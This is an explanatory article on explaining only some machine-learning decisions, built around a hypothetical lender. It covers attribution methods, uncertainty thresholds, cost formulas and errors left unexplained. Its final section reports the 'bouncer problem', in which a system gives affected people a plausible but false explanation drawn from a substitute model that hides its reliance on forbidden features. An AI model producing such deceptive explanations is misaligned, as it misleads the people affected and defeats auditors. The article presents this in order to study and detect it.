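# Explaining only some model decisions: uncertainty triggers, explanations on request, and the decisions left unexplained

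## What selective explanation is and why it is done

Selective explanation means explaining only some of a machine-learning model's decisions. An explanation here is an account of why the model made one particular decision, such as turning down a loan applicant. The usual motive is to save computation, because many explanation methods take far more computing than the decisions they explain. Other motives are that people have limited time to read explanations and that some explanations are too unreliable to be worth showing.

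A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide 100,000 loan applications, running it once per decision. If the lender's explanation method needs another 5,000 runs per applicant, an ordinary setting for one of the most widely used methods, explaining every decision takes 500 million runs. The lender can do all those runs, look for a method that needs less computation, or explain only some of the decisions.

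### How methods explain a single decision

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the output. For a rejected loan application, it might show that income lowered the model's approval score a lot and existing debts lowered it somewhat less. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Suppose the model's average approval probability is 0.60. Given only this applicant's income, the expected probability falls to 0.40. Given only the debts, it falls to 0.50, and given both it falls to 0.20. Income therefore accounts for a drop of 0.20 if it enters first and 0.30 if it enters after the debts. SHAP averages the two and scores income at −0.25. The same reckoning gives debts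 −0.15, and the scores add up to the whole drop of 0.40. With *d* features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* ranges over every subset of *F* that excludes feature *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's expected output given only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which the features before *i* are exactly those in *S*. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive scoring that meets all three of these conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution to the model rises.

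Exact SHAP values are hard to compute because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Two features give four sets, twenty give more than a million, and thirty give more than a billion. With *d* features, each explanation takes 2<sup>*d*</sup> model runs, according to Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) in *Selective Explanations*. The number of runs can be higher because most models cannot accept an application with blanks in it, so SHAP has to fill the gaps with typical values or average over many fillings. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, evaluates a sample of the sets and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. It still needs thousands of model evaluations per case, according to Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

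LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), computes its scores differently. It generates altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Because LIME treats the model as a black box, it can find out how the output changes around the applicant only by running the model repeatedly. With 5,000 copies, each explanation took Ribeiro and colleagues just under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), and about ten minutes for an image-recognition network. At those speeds, 100,000 explanations would take about three and a half days for the forest and nearly two years for the network.

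Not all explanations take this much computing time. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to avoid the enumeration. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed it on 5,000 cases of network traffic. It took 701 seconds for a random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, a different kind of tree model. At the XGBoost rate, the lender could explain all 100,000 decisions in about half a minute, so computing time would give it no reason to be selective.

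A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, though Wachter and colleagues think that several varied ones will often help more, since the smallest change may be one the applicant cannot make. The amount of computation depends on the search method. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look up the most similar training case with a different label, which takes no further model runs and guarantees a realistic example.

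### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many selective systems choose which decisions to explain by how uncertain the model is, and that uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data, and more data would not remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a coin toss, where no further information will help someone predict the result. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model having seen too little relevant data. In their example, someone may be just as unsure whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary would settle it. For the lender, aleatoric uncertainty is high where applicants with near-identical files sometimes repay and sometimes default, while epistemic uncertainty is high for an applicant unlike anyone in the lender's records.

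A single model's output does not separate the two, so practitioners often use a group of models, called an ensemble. They might train several models on different resamplings of the data, or run one neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). If the members disagree about an applicant, the data did not settle the question. The simplest measure of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the members' predictions,

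$$U_{\text{epi}}(x) = \operatorname{Var}_m\bigl[f_m(y=k \mid x)\bigr]$$

where *f<sub>m</sub>* is the probability that member *m* gives to class *k*, say "will default".

The other common method uses entropy, which for a two-way question runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (fifty-fifty). Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is what remains:

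$$\underbrace{H\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_m p_m\Bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

Three invented applicants and an ensemble of four models show how the measures behave.

| Applicant | Predicted probability of default | Variance | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
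| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Applicants A and B have the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty. A rule based on total uncertainty treats them alike, while a rule based on epistemic uncertainty selects only B. Applicant C has low uncertainty on every measure, but if C in fact repays, the lender has made a confident error, meaning a decision that was wrong despite its low uncertainty.

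The entropy split has known defects. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, cite earlier work showing that its epistemic part does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, when it should. They prefer to split the variance. For applicant B, this divides the total variance of 0.25 into an aleatoric part of 0.09 and an epistemic part of 0.16.

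Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found a further problem in the arithmetic itself. With *N* members, some combinations of the two parts are impossible when the aleatoric part is below 1/*N* of a bit. Once every member is close enough to certain of the same answer, the epistemic part must be smaller than the aleatoric one. In their image-classification experiments, the epistemic share of the total also shrank as the networks grew, to about 20 percent for the largest, and rose when they added members. If a lender moved to a bigger model, its epistemic readings could therefore fall, and a fixed threshold would then select different cases from the same applicants.

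### Calibration, stability and faithfulness

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of the decisions it makes with 90 percent confidence are correct. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a model that, on a task about empathy, gave 78 percent of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 and got only 38 percent of those items right. On most of the other tasks, its confidence was still useful for ranking items. A sound ranking is enough for a lender that explains the least certain fifth of its decisions, but a lender that explains every decision below 90 percent confidence needs the confidence values themselves to be accurate.

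Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Mikriukov and colleagues add small amounts of noise to a case, explain it again, and use Kendall's τ to compare how the two explanations order the features. Kendall's τ is the number of feature pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs, so 1 means an identical ordering and −1 a complete reversal. Zhu and colleagues measure the worst case, which is the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input among 30 slightly altered inputs.

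Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation identifies what the model relied on. One way to test it is to replace the explanation's top-ranked features with typical values and measure how much the output changes. If the output hardly changes, the explanation probably identified the wrong features. Stability doesn't establish faithfulness, because a method that ranked income first for every applicant would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the model.

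### Choosing which cases to explain

A system can choose which decisions to explain based on uncertainty, on the outcome or risk, or on whether someone asks. This choice determines the explanation coverage, the share of decisions that receive an explanation. The deferral rate is the remaining share, for which the system computes no explanation.

Choosing which decisions to explain by their uncertainty comes from an older idea in pattern recognition, the reject option, under which a classifier declines to decide whenever its best guess is not probable enough. C. K. Chow analysed this option in 1970 and showed how the classifier's error rate trades off against its rejection rate. The idea is in everyday use, and *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds, in which the system accepts clear matches, rejects clear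 non-matches, and sends the cases in between to a person. Selective explanation also uses a threshold, but only to determine who gets an explanation. The lender's model still approves or refuses every applicant.

"Triggered by uncertainty" can mean either of two opposite rules, however. An explain-when-uncertain rule explains the cases whose uncertainty is above the threshold, because doubtful decisions are more often wrong and the model's reasons are more useful to a person checking them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) applies a mild form of this to advice for human decision-makers. Its system always explains the model's first choice and also explains the runner-up when confidence is low, like an assistant who says more when unsure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also use more computation on doubtful cases, but they measure doubt about the explanation. Every case gets a quick explanation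 from a model trained to imitate SHAP, and a method that needs more computation improves those that look inaccurate. They call this "selective explanations" in their title, although every case is explained.

An explain-when-certain rule withholds explanations when uncertainty is above a threshold, because they are likely to be unreliable. Zhu and colleagues argue that an explanation describes the model, so there is not much worth describing where the model had little data to learn from. They would instead tell the user that the model lacks training for this kind of case. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, adds that explaining a very uncertain prediction can create false confidence in it.

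Because the four models split over applicant B, B is among the first to get an explanation under the first rule and among the first to go without one under the second. The rules differ mostly in purpose. Someone who wants to catch bad decisions will look at B, while someone who wants only dependable explanations will leave B out. Mikriukov and colleagues propose sending uncertain cases to a more thorough method if every case must have an explanation, and skipping them if the budget is short.

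Choosing which decisions to explain by their outcome or risk requires no measure of uncertainty. The lender might explain every adverse decision (one that goes against the applicant) or every loan above a certain size. Tolay's equivalents in network security are alerts and other cases with a defined security priority. This approach is attractive because it provides explanations where more is at stake. Refused applicants often want reasons that approved applicants seldom need, and some laws require reasons for every refusal.

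An on-demand explanation is one that the system produces or shows only when a user or an affected person asks for it. The best-known early example is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for information, the doctor could type "why" and see the rule it was trying to apply. This took almost no extra computation, because the program followed written rules and only had to display the current one. A lender using Kernel SHAP has to compute each explanation after the request arrives, but only for the people who ask. The drawback is that someone has to think of asking. *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small screens, recommends showing them automatically when there is a model error to manage or the user is surprised or confused, which requires the system to detect those moments.

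Under all of these rules, the decisions left unexplained may escape scrutiny. If the lender explains a fifth of its decisions, 80,000 go unexplained, and they may share a fault that nobody sees. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it scored 94 percent on held-out data. An explanation then showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A model tends to be confident when it uses so strong a cue, so a rule that explains only uncertain decisions would tend to skip these cases. Wachter and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing counterfactual explanations for both positive and negative decisions. It would take less work to explain a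 small random sample of decisions in addition to those the rule selects. A fault this common should show up after a few dozen explanations, provided that the sample includes confident cases.

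## How a threshold selects cases and what it saves, in theory

An uncertainty rule has to select cases before the system computes any explanations. For each new applicant, the lender estimates the model's uncertainty and compares it with a threshold. Depending on the result, the lender explains the decision, skips the explanation, or sends the case to a method that needs more runs. Testing the explanation itself for stability or faithfulness would be more direct, but those tests need a finished explanation and much more computation, as Mikriukov and colleagues point out.

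How the lender gets the estimate depends on its model. A random forest provides one with every prediction, based on how much its trees disagree. A neural network with Monte Carlo dropout might need 50 extra runs. Boosted tree models such as LightGBM have no estimate of their own that is quick to compute, so Mikriukov and colleagues train a random forest on the same data and use its uncertainty instead. They warn that this may select the wrong cases where the two models' decision boundaries differ.

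Zhu and colleagues give no explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high. Among the remaining cases, those with high aleatoric uncertainty get a counterfactual and those with low aleatoric uncertainty get a feature attribution. They reason that where aleatoric uncertainty is high, near-identical applicants sometimes repay and sometimes default, so a case with the opposite outcome is probably close by and the counterfactual requires only a small change. A feature attribution there might have to list many features, and its scores could shift with a slight change in the applicant's data.

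### Fixed thresholds and percentiles

The lender could set the threshold at a fixed number, such as an ensemble variance of 0.10. One of Tolay's five policies for network security does this by explaining a case when the model's probability of an attack is between 0.40 and 0.60. A fixed number is easy to state, but nobody knows in advance how many cases it will select.

The alternative is to choose the share of cases and let the data supply the number. The lender computes the uncertainty *s(x)* of every case in a calibration set of past applications, and takes the lowest value that at least a share *α* of them do not exceed. In the notation of Monteiro Paes and colleagues,

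$$t_\alpha = \min\{\,t : \Pr\nolimits_{\text{cal}}[s(x) \le t] \ge \alpha\,\}$$

With *α* at 0.95, about 5 percent of similar applicants will exceed the threshold. Selecting cases this way often requires only a sound ranking of them, as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that can decline to decide, also notes. Mikriukov and colleagues found no threshold that suits every dataset and recommend percentiles as a reasonable default.

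A small calibration set makes the percentile unreliable. If the lender calibrates on 200 applications, only ten lie above the 95th percentile, and the true share of applicants above the threshold could easily be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent, or 2,000 to 8,000 explanations per 100,000 applicants. With 10,000 calibration cases, the range narrows to roughly 4,600 to 5,400. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends using a large enough holdout set and setting the threshold conservatively, based on a confidence bound on the share.

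Even a large calibration set helps only while new applicants resemble the old ones. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) gives the corresponding result for prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers meant to contain the right one at a guaranteed rate. The guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Otherwise, the rate can fall short by up to twice the average distance between the old and new distributions. For example, a distance of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, could reduce a guaranteed 95 percent to 85 percent.

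Suppose the lender starts taking applications from a new region, and 15 percent of all applicants now exceed the old 95th percentile. The lender calibrated this threshold only once, so it stays fixed even though the applicants have changed. Under an explain-when-uncertain rule, the workload triples from 5,000 explanations to 15,000. Under an explain-when-certain rule, coverage falls from 95 to 85 percent, and many of the applicants who lose their explanations are probably from the new region.

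The lender could instead recalculate the percentile every week from recent applications. An explain-when-uncertain rule would then still produce 5,000 explanations, but only because the higher threshold would exclude 10,000 applicants who would have received one under the old threshold. If two people with identical files applied in different weeks, one might get an explanation and the other might not, depending on who else applied. If applicants became easier to judge, a fixed threshold would select fewer of them, while the weekly percentile would still select 5 percent, including some whose predictions had little uncertainty.

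Recalculating the percentile can also hide the change in applicants that a fixed threshold would reveal. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) presents a way to detect such changes using confidence thresholds. The method computes bounds on the share of cases that should clear each threshold, then checks those shares in each window of recent cases. Systematic violations of the bounds indicate that the incoming cases have changed. The check doesn't require correct answers, so a lender could run it without waiting to see who defaults. In the paper's image-recognition experiments, it detected changes better overall than standard statistical comparisons of old and new data. A lender with a firm computing budget could recalculate the percentile weekly and run this check against the original threshold.

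### The saving in model runs

Let *m* be the number of model runs per uncertainty estimate, *d* the number per explanation, and *ν* the deferral rate. For *N* decisions, explaining everything takes *Nd* runs. A selective system spends *Nm* runs on estimating uncertainty, because it has to do so for every case, and *N*(1 − *ν*)*d* on the explanations it goes on to produce. Dividing its total by *Nd* gives the relative cost that Mikriukov and colleagues use:

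$$q = \frac{Nm + N(1-\nu)d}{Nd} = \frac{m}{d} + (1-\nu)$$

Suppose the lender uses *m* = 50 runs to estimate the uncertainty of each decision and *d* = 5,000 runs to produce each explanation, and explains 5 percent of its 100,000 decisions. Then *q* is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. The uncertainty estimates take 5 million runs and the 5,000 explanations take 25 million, so the total is 30 million runs instead of the 500 million needed to explain every decision.

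The saving depends heavily on the gap between *m* and *d*, as some other settings for the same 100,000 decisions show.

| Runs per uncertainty estimate (*m*) | Runs per explanation (*d*) | Share explained | Relative cost (*q*) | Runs, selective | Runs, explaining all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5% | 0.06 | 30 million | 500 million |
| 50 | 5,000 | 50% | 0.51 | 255 million | 500 million |
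| 1 | 5,000 | 5% | 0.0502 | 25.1 million | 500 million |
| 50 | 100 | 5% | 0.55 | 5.5 million | 10 million |
| 50 | 50 | 5% | 1.05 | 5.25 million | 5 million |

The row with *m* = 1 is for a model that is already an ensemble, which produces the uncertainty along with the prediction. In the last row, selection takes more runs than explaining everything. Selection saves runs only if the deferral rate is higher than *m*/*d*, which is 1 percent in the lender's original setting and 100 percent in the last row.

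The formula includes the share of cases explained but not which cases they are. Explaining the 5,000 most uncertain decisions takes 30 million runs, and so does explaining the 5,000 most certain, so the saving is no reason to prefer either side of the threshold. It also isn't a reason to use uncertainty at all, since the lender could explain 5,000 randomly chosen applicants with 25 million runs. The extra 5 million runs are worthwhile only if uncertainty selects cases that are more useful to explain than random ones, or cases whose explanations are more reliable.

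The formula also assumes that a deferred case takes no further computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, whose system gives every case at least a quick explanation, work from a budget instead. The quick explanation takes one run and the thorough method adds *n* more, so if a share *α* of cases get only the quick one, the average is 1 + (1 − *α*)*n* runs per case. An average budget of *B* runs then requires

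$$\alpha = \frac{n + 1 - B}{n}$$

The lender's 30 million runs average 300 per applicant. With *n* at 5,000, *α* is about 0.94, so 94 percent of applicants would get the quick explanation and 6 percent the thorough one, for the same computation as explaining 5 percent and skipping the rest. This excludes the computation needed to train the quick explainer on example explanations. For a dataset with 12 features, Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 approximate explanations of 145 runs each, or 290,000 runs. If an explainer trained that way were accurate enough for loan applicants, the lender would have little reason to leave anyone without an explanation.

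### Deciding which explanations are worth their cost

Choosing which decisions to explain requires knowing what an explanation is for. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that explanations "are not free". A doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. New graduates therefore have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors do not, because they are less likely to make mistakes and their time is worth more.

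"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" finds that society expects an explanation under three conditions. First, the decision must affect someone other than the person who made it. An investor may owe an explanation for losing a client's money, but owes none for losing their own. Second, knowing whether the decision was wrong must have some value, usually because somebody can compensate for it or decide better next time. Third, people must have some reason to suspect an error. The reason can be inadequate inputs, such as when a lender never checked the applicant's credit report, an outcome that makes no sense, or a decision-maker who stands to gain from deciding badly.

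These conditions come in degrees, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues let strength in one make up for weakness in another. A serious injury that someone can put right calls for less evidence of error, and strong evidence of error can justify explaining a minor harm. They give no formula, but multiplication captures this trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that the decision is wrong, *r* the chance that an explanation exposes the error in time for someone to correct it, *H* the harm that the correction would prevent, and *C* the cost of the explanation, including the time someone spends reading it. The rule is then to explain when

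$$p \times r \times H > C$$

Suppose that each explanation costs the lender £2, mostly in staff time, and that explaining a wrong decision exposes the error 30 percent of the time. The model refuses one customer a £100 overdraft, with a 40 percent chance of being wrong and £10 of harm if it is. The expected benefit of explaining is 0.4 × 0.3 × £10 = £1.20, which is less than the cost. The model refuses another customer a mortgage, with only a 2 percent chance of being wrong but £20,000 of harm if it is. The expected benefit is then 0.02 × 0.3 × £20,000 = £120, sixty times the cost. A lender that explained only uncertain decisions would probably explain the overdraft refusal but not the mortgage refusal.

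Dividing both sides by *rH* gives the error probability above which an explanation is worthwhile, *C*/(*rH*), which is 67 percent for the overdraft and about 1 in 3,000 for the mortgage. A single threshold on the chance of error makes sense only if the stakes, and the chance of catching a mistake, are similar across all the decisions. Otherwise the lender needs a lower threshold for larger loans. One of Tolay's policies uses a much lower threshold for missed attacks. It explains every predicted attack, and also explains traffic that the model calls harmless if the probability of an attack exceeds a threshold between about 0.5 and 1.1 percent, depending on the model.

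The rule also helps explain why people propose opposite uncertainty rules. Explaining uncertain cases makes sense if uncertainty mainly raises *p*, while withholding those explanations makes sense if it mainly lowers *r*, because an unreliable explanation is less likely to expose a mistake. Both effects may occur together. Suppose that *p* is 2 percent for the lender's most certain decisions, 15 percent for the middle group and 40 percent for the least certain, and that *r* is 30, 20 and 3 percent for the same groups. The products are 0.6, 3 and 1.2 percent, so with equal stakes the lender should explain the middle group first, which neither rule would do. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. The lender would have to measure *r* by watching people use explanations, and it couldn't rely on the model's confidence for *p*, because that may be badly calibrated.

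*H* is easy to set too low, because finding a fault in one applicant's file could prevent the same mistake for hundreds of later applicants. Explanations can also be useful when an error is unlikely. For example, Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a decision-maker may offer one voluntarily to increase trust.

A lender that skips an explanation may still be able to give one later. If a refused applicant sends evidence of a mistake, *p* rises, and an explanation that wasn't worth £2 at first may become worth it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a person can usually reconstruct their reasons afterwards, but an AI system can do so only if its designers planned for it. To explain a decision later, the lender would have to keep the applicant's data and the version of the model that made the decision.

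### Cheaper explanations and stored ones

Selection is worth little when explanations already take little computation. Mikriukov and colleagues say that filtering may add unnecessary complexity for such methods, including TreeSHAP. Skipping half of the lender's 100,000 explanations would save about fifteen seconds on a fast tree model, though the time saved could still matter on a slower one.

The lender could also use fewer runs per explanation. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) note in *Green LIME* that LIME wastes many runs because it draws its altered copies at random, and some land so far from the original case that they get almost no weight in the linear model. Their method instead chooses the copies using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for getting the most information from a limited number of observations. They developed it for tabular data and for models that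 predict a number.

The lender's selective system uses an average of 300 runs per applicant, so any method that produces a good enough explanation in fewer runs would let the lender explain all 100,000 decisions with less computation. The lender would then need no threshold, because every decision would be explained. Selection would still reduce the time people spend reading explanations.

A system can also store explanations and reuse them for similar cases. Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, built such a system for small devices that run models locally. When a device requests an explanation, the system searches its store for the most similar earlier inputs. It reuses an explanation if the two inputs are close enough, the model gave both the same prediction, the explanation meets the required fidelity (how closely it reproduces the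 model's outputs), and the model has not changed since. If the model has changed, the system tests the old explanation on 15 altered copies of the new input, whereas computing a new explanation with LIME or SHAP would take more than 1,000 runs of the model.

Singh and Roy tested this on factory quality control, vehicle perception and patient monitoring. The system found a reusable explanation for 72 percent of requests, and the average response took 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 for a similar system without a store. Fidelity was 0.923, slightly lower than the 0.945 for new explanations computed in the cloud. The test on 15 copies detected 95.5 percent of the explanations that were no longer valid, and without it fidelity fell to 0.887.

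If the lender reused explanations at the same 72 percent rate, it would compute 28,000 new ones for its 100,000 applicants, which takes 140 million runs. If every reused explanation also needed the 15-run test, that would add about 1 million runs. The total is nearly five times the 30 million runs the selective system needs to explain only 5 percent of decisions, but every applicant gets an explanation. To match those 30 million runs, the lender would have to reuse explanations for about 94 percent of applicants.

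Reuse assumes that similar inputs with the same prediction have similar explanations. This assumption is least safe where explanations are unstable, and experiments by Mikriukov and colleagues link instability to high epistemic uncertainty. A lender could therefore reuse explanations when the model is certain about an applicant and compute new ones for the rest. Singh and Roy list other limits. The store takes two to four hours to fill, frequent changes to the model make its contents obsolete, and the system is a poor fit where it can reuse fewer than 30 percent of explanations. Stored explanations can also reveal sensitive information, which is a serious problem if one applicant's explanation draws on another's file. The system doesn't yet handle counterfactuals, which depend more closely on the individual input. Telling an applicant that £45,000 would have secured the loan doesn't help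 if the figure came from someone else's application.

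## What selected explanations cannot show, in theory

Suppose the lender explains the most uncertain 5 percent of its 100,000 decisions. Of these 5,000, 30 percent are wrong, compared with 1 percent of the other 95,000. The explained group contains 1,500 errors and the unexplained group contains 950, so 39 percent of all errors get no explanation. Uncertainty predicts errors very well in this example, since an explained decision is thirty times as likely to be wrong as an unexplained one. The unexplained group still contains many errors because it is nineteen times as large.

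If *c* is the share of decisions explained, and *e*<sub>unc</sub> and *e*<sub>con</sub> are the error rates among uncertain and confident decisions, then

$$\text{share of errors unexplained} = \frac{(1-c)\,e_{\text{con}}}{c\,e_{\text{unc}} + (1-c)\,e_{\text{con}}}$$

This share grows quickly if the model is overconfident, so that more of its confident decisions are wrong than its stated confidence implies.

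| Error rate among confident decisions | Errors explained | Errors unexplained | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 950 | 39% |
| 2% | 1,500 | 1,900 | 56% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 2,850 | 66% |
| 5% | 1,500 | 4,750 | 76% |

With a fixed uncertainty threshold, overconfidence can also reduce the number of decisions that are explained. Suppose the model makes the same 2,450 errors but only 2,000 decisions exceed the threshold. At the 30 percent error rate, the lender explains 600 errors and misses 1,850, which is again 76 percent of all errors.

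Selecting uncertain cases can miss similar shares of errors in real systems. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models that judge the sentiment of a text towards a named person or organisation. About 68 percent of the errors on one dataset, and 56 percent on another, fall outside the least confident tenth of predictions. A system for orthopaedic notes in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) sets aside 28 percent of cases for review, but about 40 percent of its errors are among the cases it accepts.

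A rule that used the same threshold but explained only confident decisions would explain the 950 confident errors and leave the other 1,500 errors unexplained. The lender would at least know that those 1,500 were among the low-confidence decisions, a warning it doesn't have for confident errors.

### Unknown unknowns

Researchers call the errors a model makes with high confidence "unknown unknowns" and those it makes with low confidence "known unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how unknown unknowns arise, using a model trained to tell cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training pictures are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the two, so the model may ignore noses and whiskers. Given a white dog, it labels it "cat" with high confidence. A rule that explains only uncertain decisions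 would skip this case, and would tend to skip the messages that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier judged by the word "Posting".

Bad inputs can have the same effect. *R2VC* (2026) describes an automated fact-checker whose most overconfident errors came from retrieving the wrong evidence, often a page about the wrong person or thing. That evidence could still seem to fit the claim, which would explain the high confidence. The lender's model could be just as confident about an applicant whose file contained a namesake's credit report.

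Checking only the decisions where a model is unsure will miss the errors it makes confidently. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost write that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". They were working on a system that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any, so if the system correctly flags 95 percent of those pages, it wrongly passes at most one page in 20,000. A reviewer checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one such error, and would also find around 1,000 harmless pages wrongly marked as hate speech.

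Attenberg and colleagues built a game that paid people to find web pages the system would misjudge, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with the system's confidence in its wrong answer. For hate speech, the system misjudged 27 percent of the submitted pages, compared with 9 percent of pages that reviewers checked in a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the system had been fully confident that the page was harmless. The errors also shared patterns, which suggests that the system was missing whole kinds of page.

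Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of this search. Their method groups the confident cases by their features and confidence scores, then asks a person for the correct answer to a few cases from each group. It asks about more cases from groups where errors turn up, while still trying the others. On the cat and dog pictures, it soon concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and asked less about white cats, which the model had seen in training. It did better than checking random cases or the least confident ones. However, Lakkaraju and colleagues had created the gap in the training pictures themselves, and they counted any confidence above 0.65 as high. They also state that the method needs errors to cluster and features that distinguish the clusters, without which it would do no better than a blind search.

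Later work combines or extends these ideas. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* approximates the model's confident predictions with readable rules and has people look for cases that contradict those rules. Other researchers look for "error slices", groups of cases that a model tends to get wrong. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms whether selected cases belong to a slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses models that first predict human-readable concepts, so changing a concept shows whether it is driving the errors.

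Most of these methods need correct answers, which a lender often lacks. It may take years to learn whether an accepted applicant repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) avoids this problem by using how often each kind of situation occurs to estimate how much of a model's real use falls in situations with too little data. The lender can use this to decide where to look, but it doesn't show that the decisions there are wrong.

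### Confidence in a decision made for a bad reason

A model can give an answer with low uncertainty for an illegitimate reason. Suppose the lender's model is not given applicants' ethnicity but has learned to refuse people from a district where most residents belong to one ethnic group, so that postcode acts as a stand-in for ethnicity. If the training data contain a strong link between that district and default, every model in an ensemble is likely to learn it. All four might give an applicant from the district a 0.95 probability of default, like applicant C in the earlier table. An explain-when-uncertain rule then skips this case and later ones like it from the district, because the model relies on the postcode in the same way each time.

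More data would not necessarily help. If the lender's records link postcode to default, more records of the same kind make the model more certain of that link. Good calibration doesn't remove the problem either. If 95 percent of these applicants really would default, the model's stated confidence is correct, but someone could still object to its use of the postcode.

The decisions may not count as errors. If the lender trained its model to reproduce the judgements of past loan officers, and those officers turned down people from the district, a refusal matches the records and the lender scores it as correct. It would not be among the 950 confident errors above, which include only decisions the lender could recognise as wrong. A low error rate among unexplained decisions is therefore weak evidence that the model made them for acceptable reasons.

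### The bouncer problem

An explanation of a decision can be dishonest. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, compare a dishonest company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them some other reason that they are likely to accept.

A company can do this automatically. Its real model decides about an applicant using any features, including forbidden ones. The company then builds a substitute model that uses only permitted features and reaches the same decision for this applicant, and explains the substitute instead. Suitable substitutes are plentiful, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models that use only permitted features agree with any one decision.

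In Le Merrer and Trédan's example, a club admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. It tells a disguised 62-year-old that it doesn't let in disguised people, and tells a disguised 49-year-old that it does. Each can confirm that they are in disguise and that the reason matches the outcome. Neither can tell from their own case that the club is lying, but they would find out if they spoke to each other.

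Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same permitted features but get different decisions. They prove that a model relying on forbidden features always has at least one such pair. If it had none, changing the forbidden features would never change a decision, so the model wouldn't be relying on them. But finding a pair can be hard. They trained neural networks on German credit data and replaced one client's four sensitive features with another's. The decision changed in 4.25 percent of cases on average, and in only 0.27 percent when they replaced just sex and personal status. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), they also say that a company could limit the number of queries and block people who send too many.

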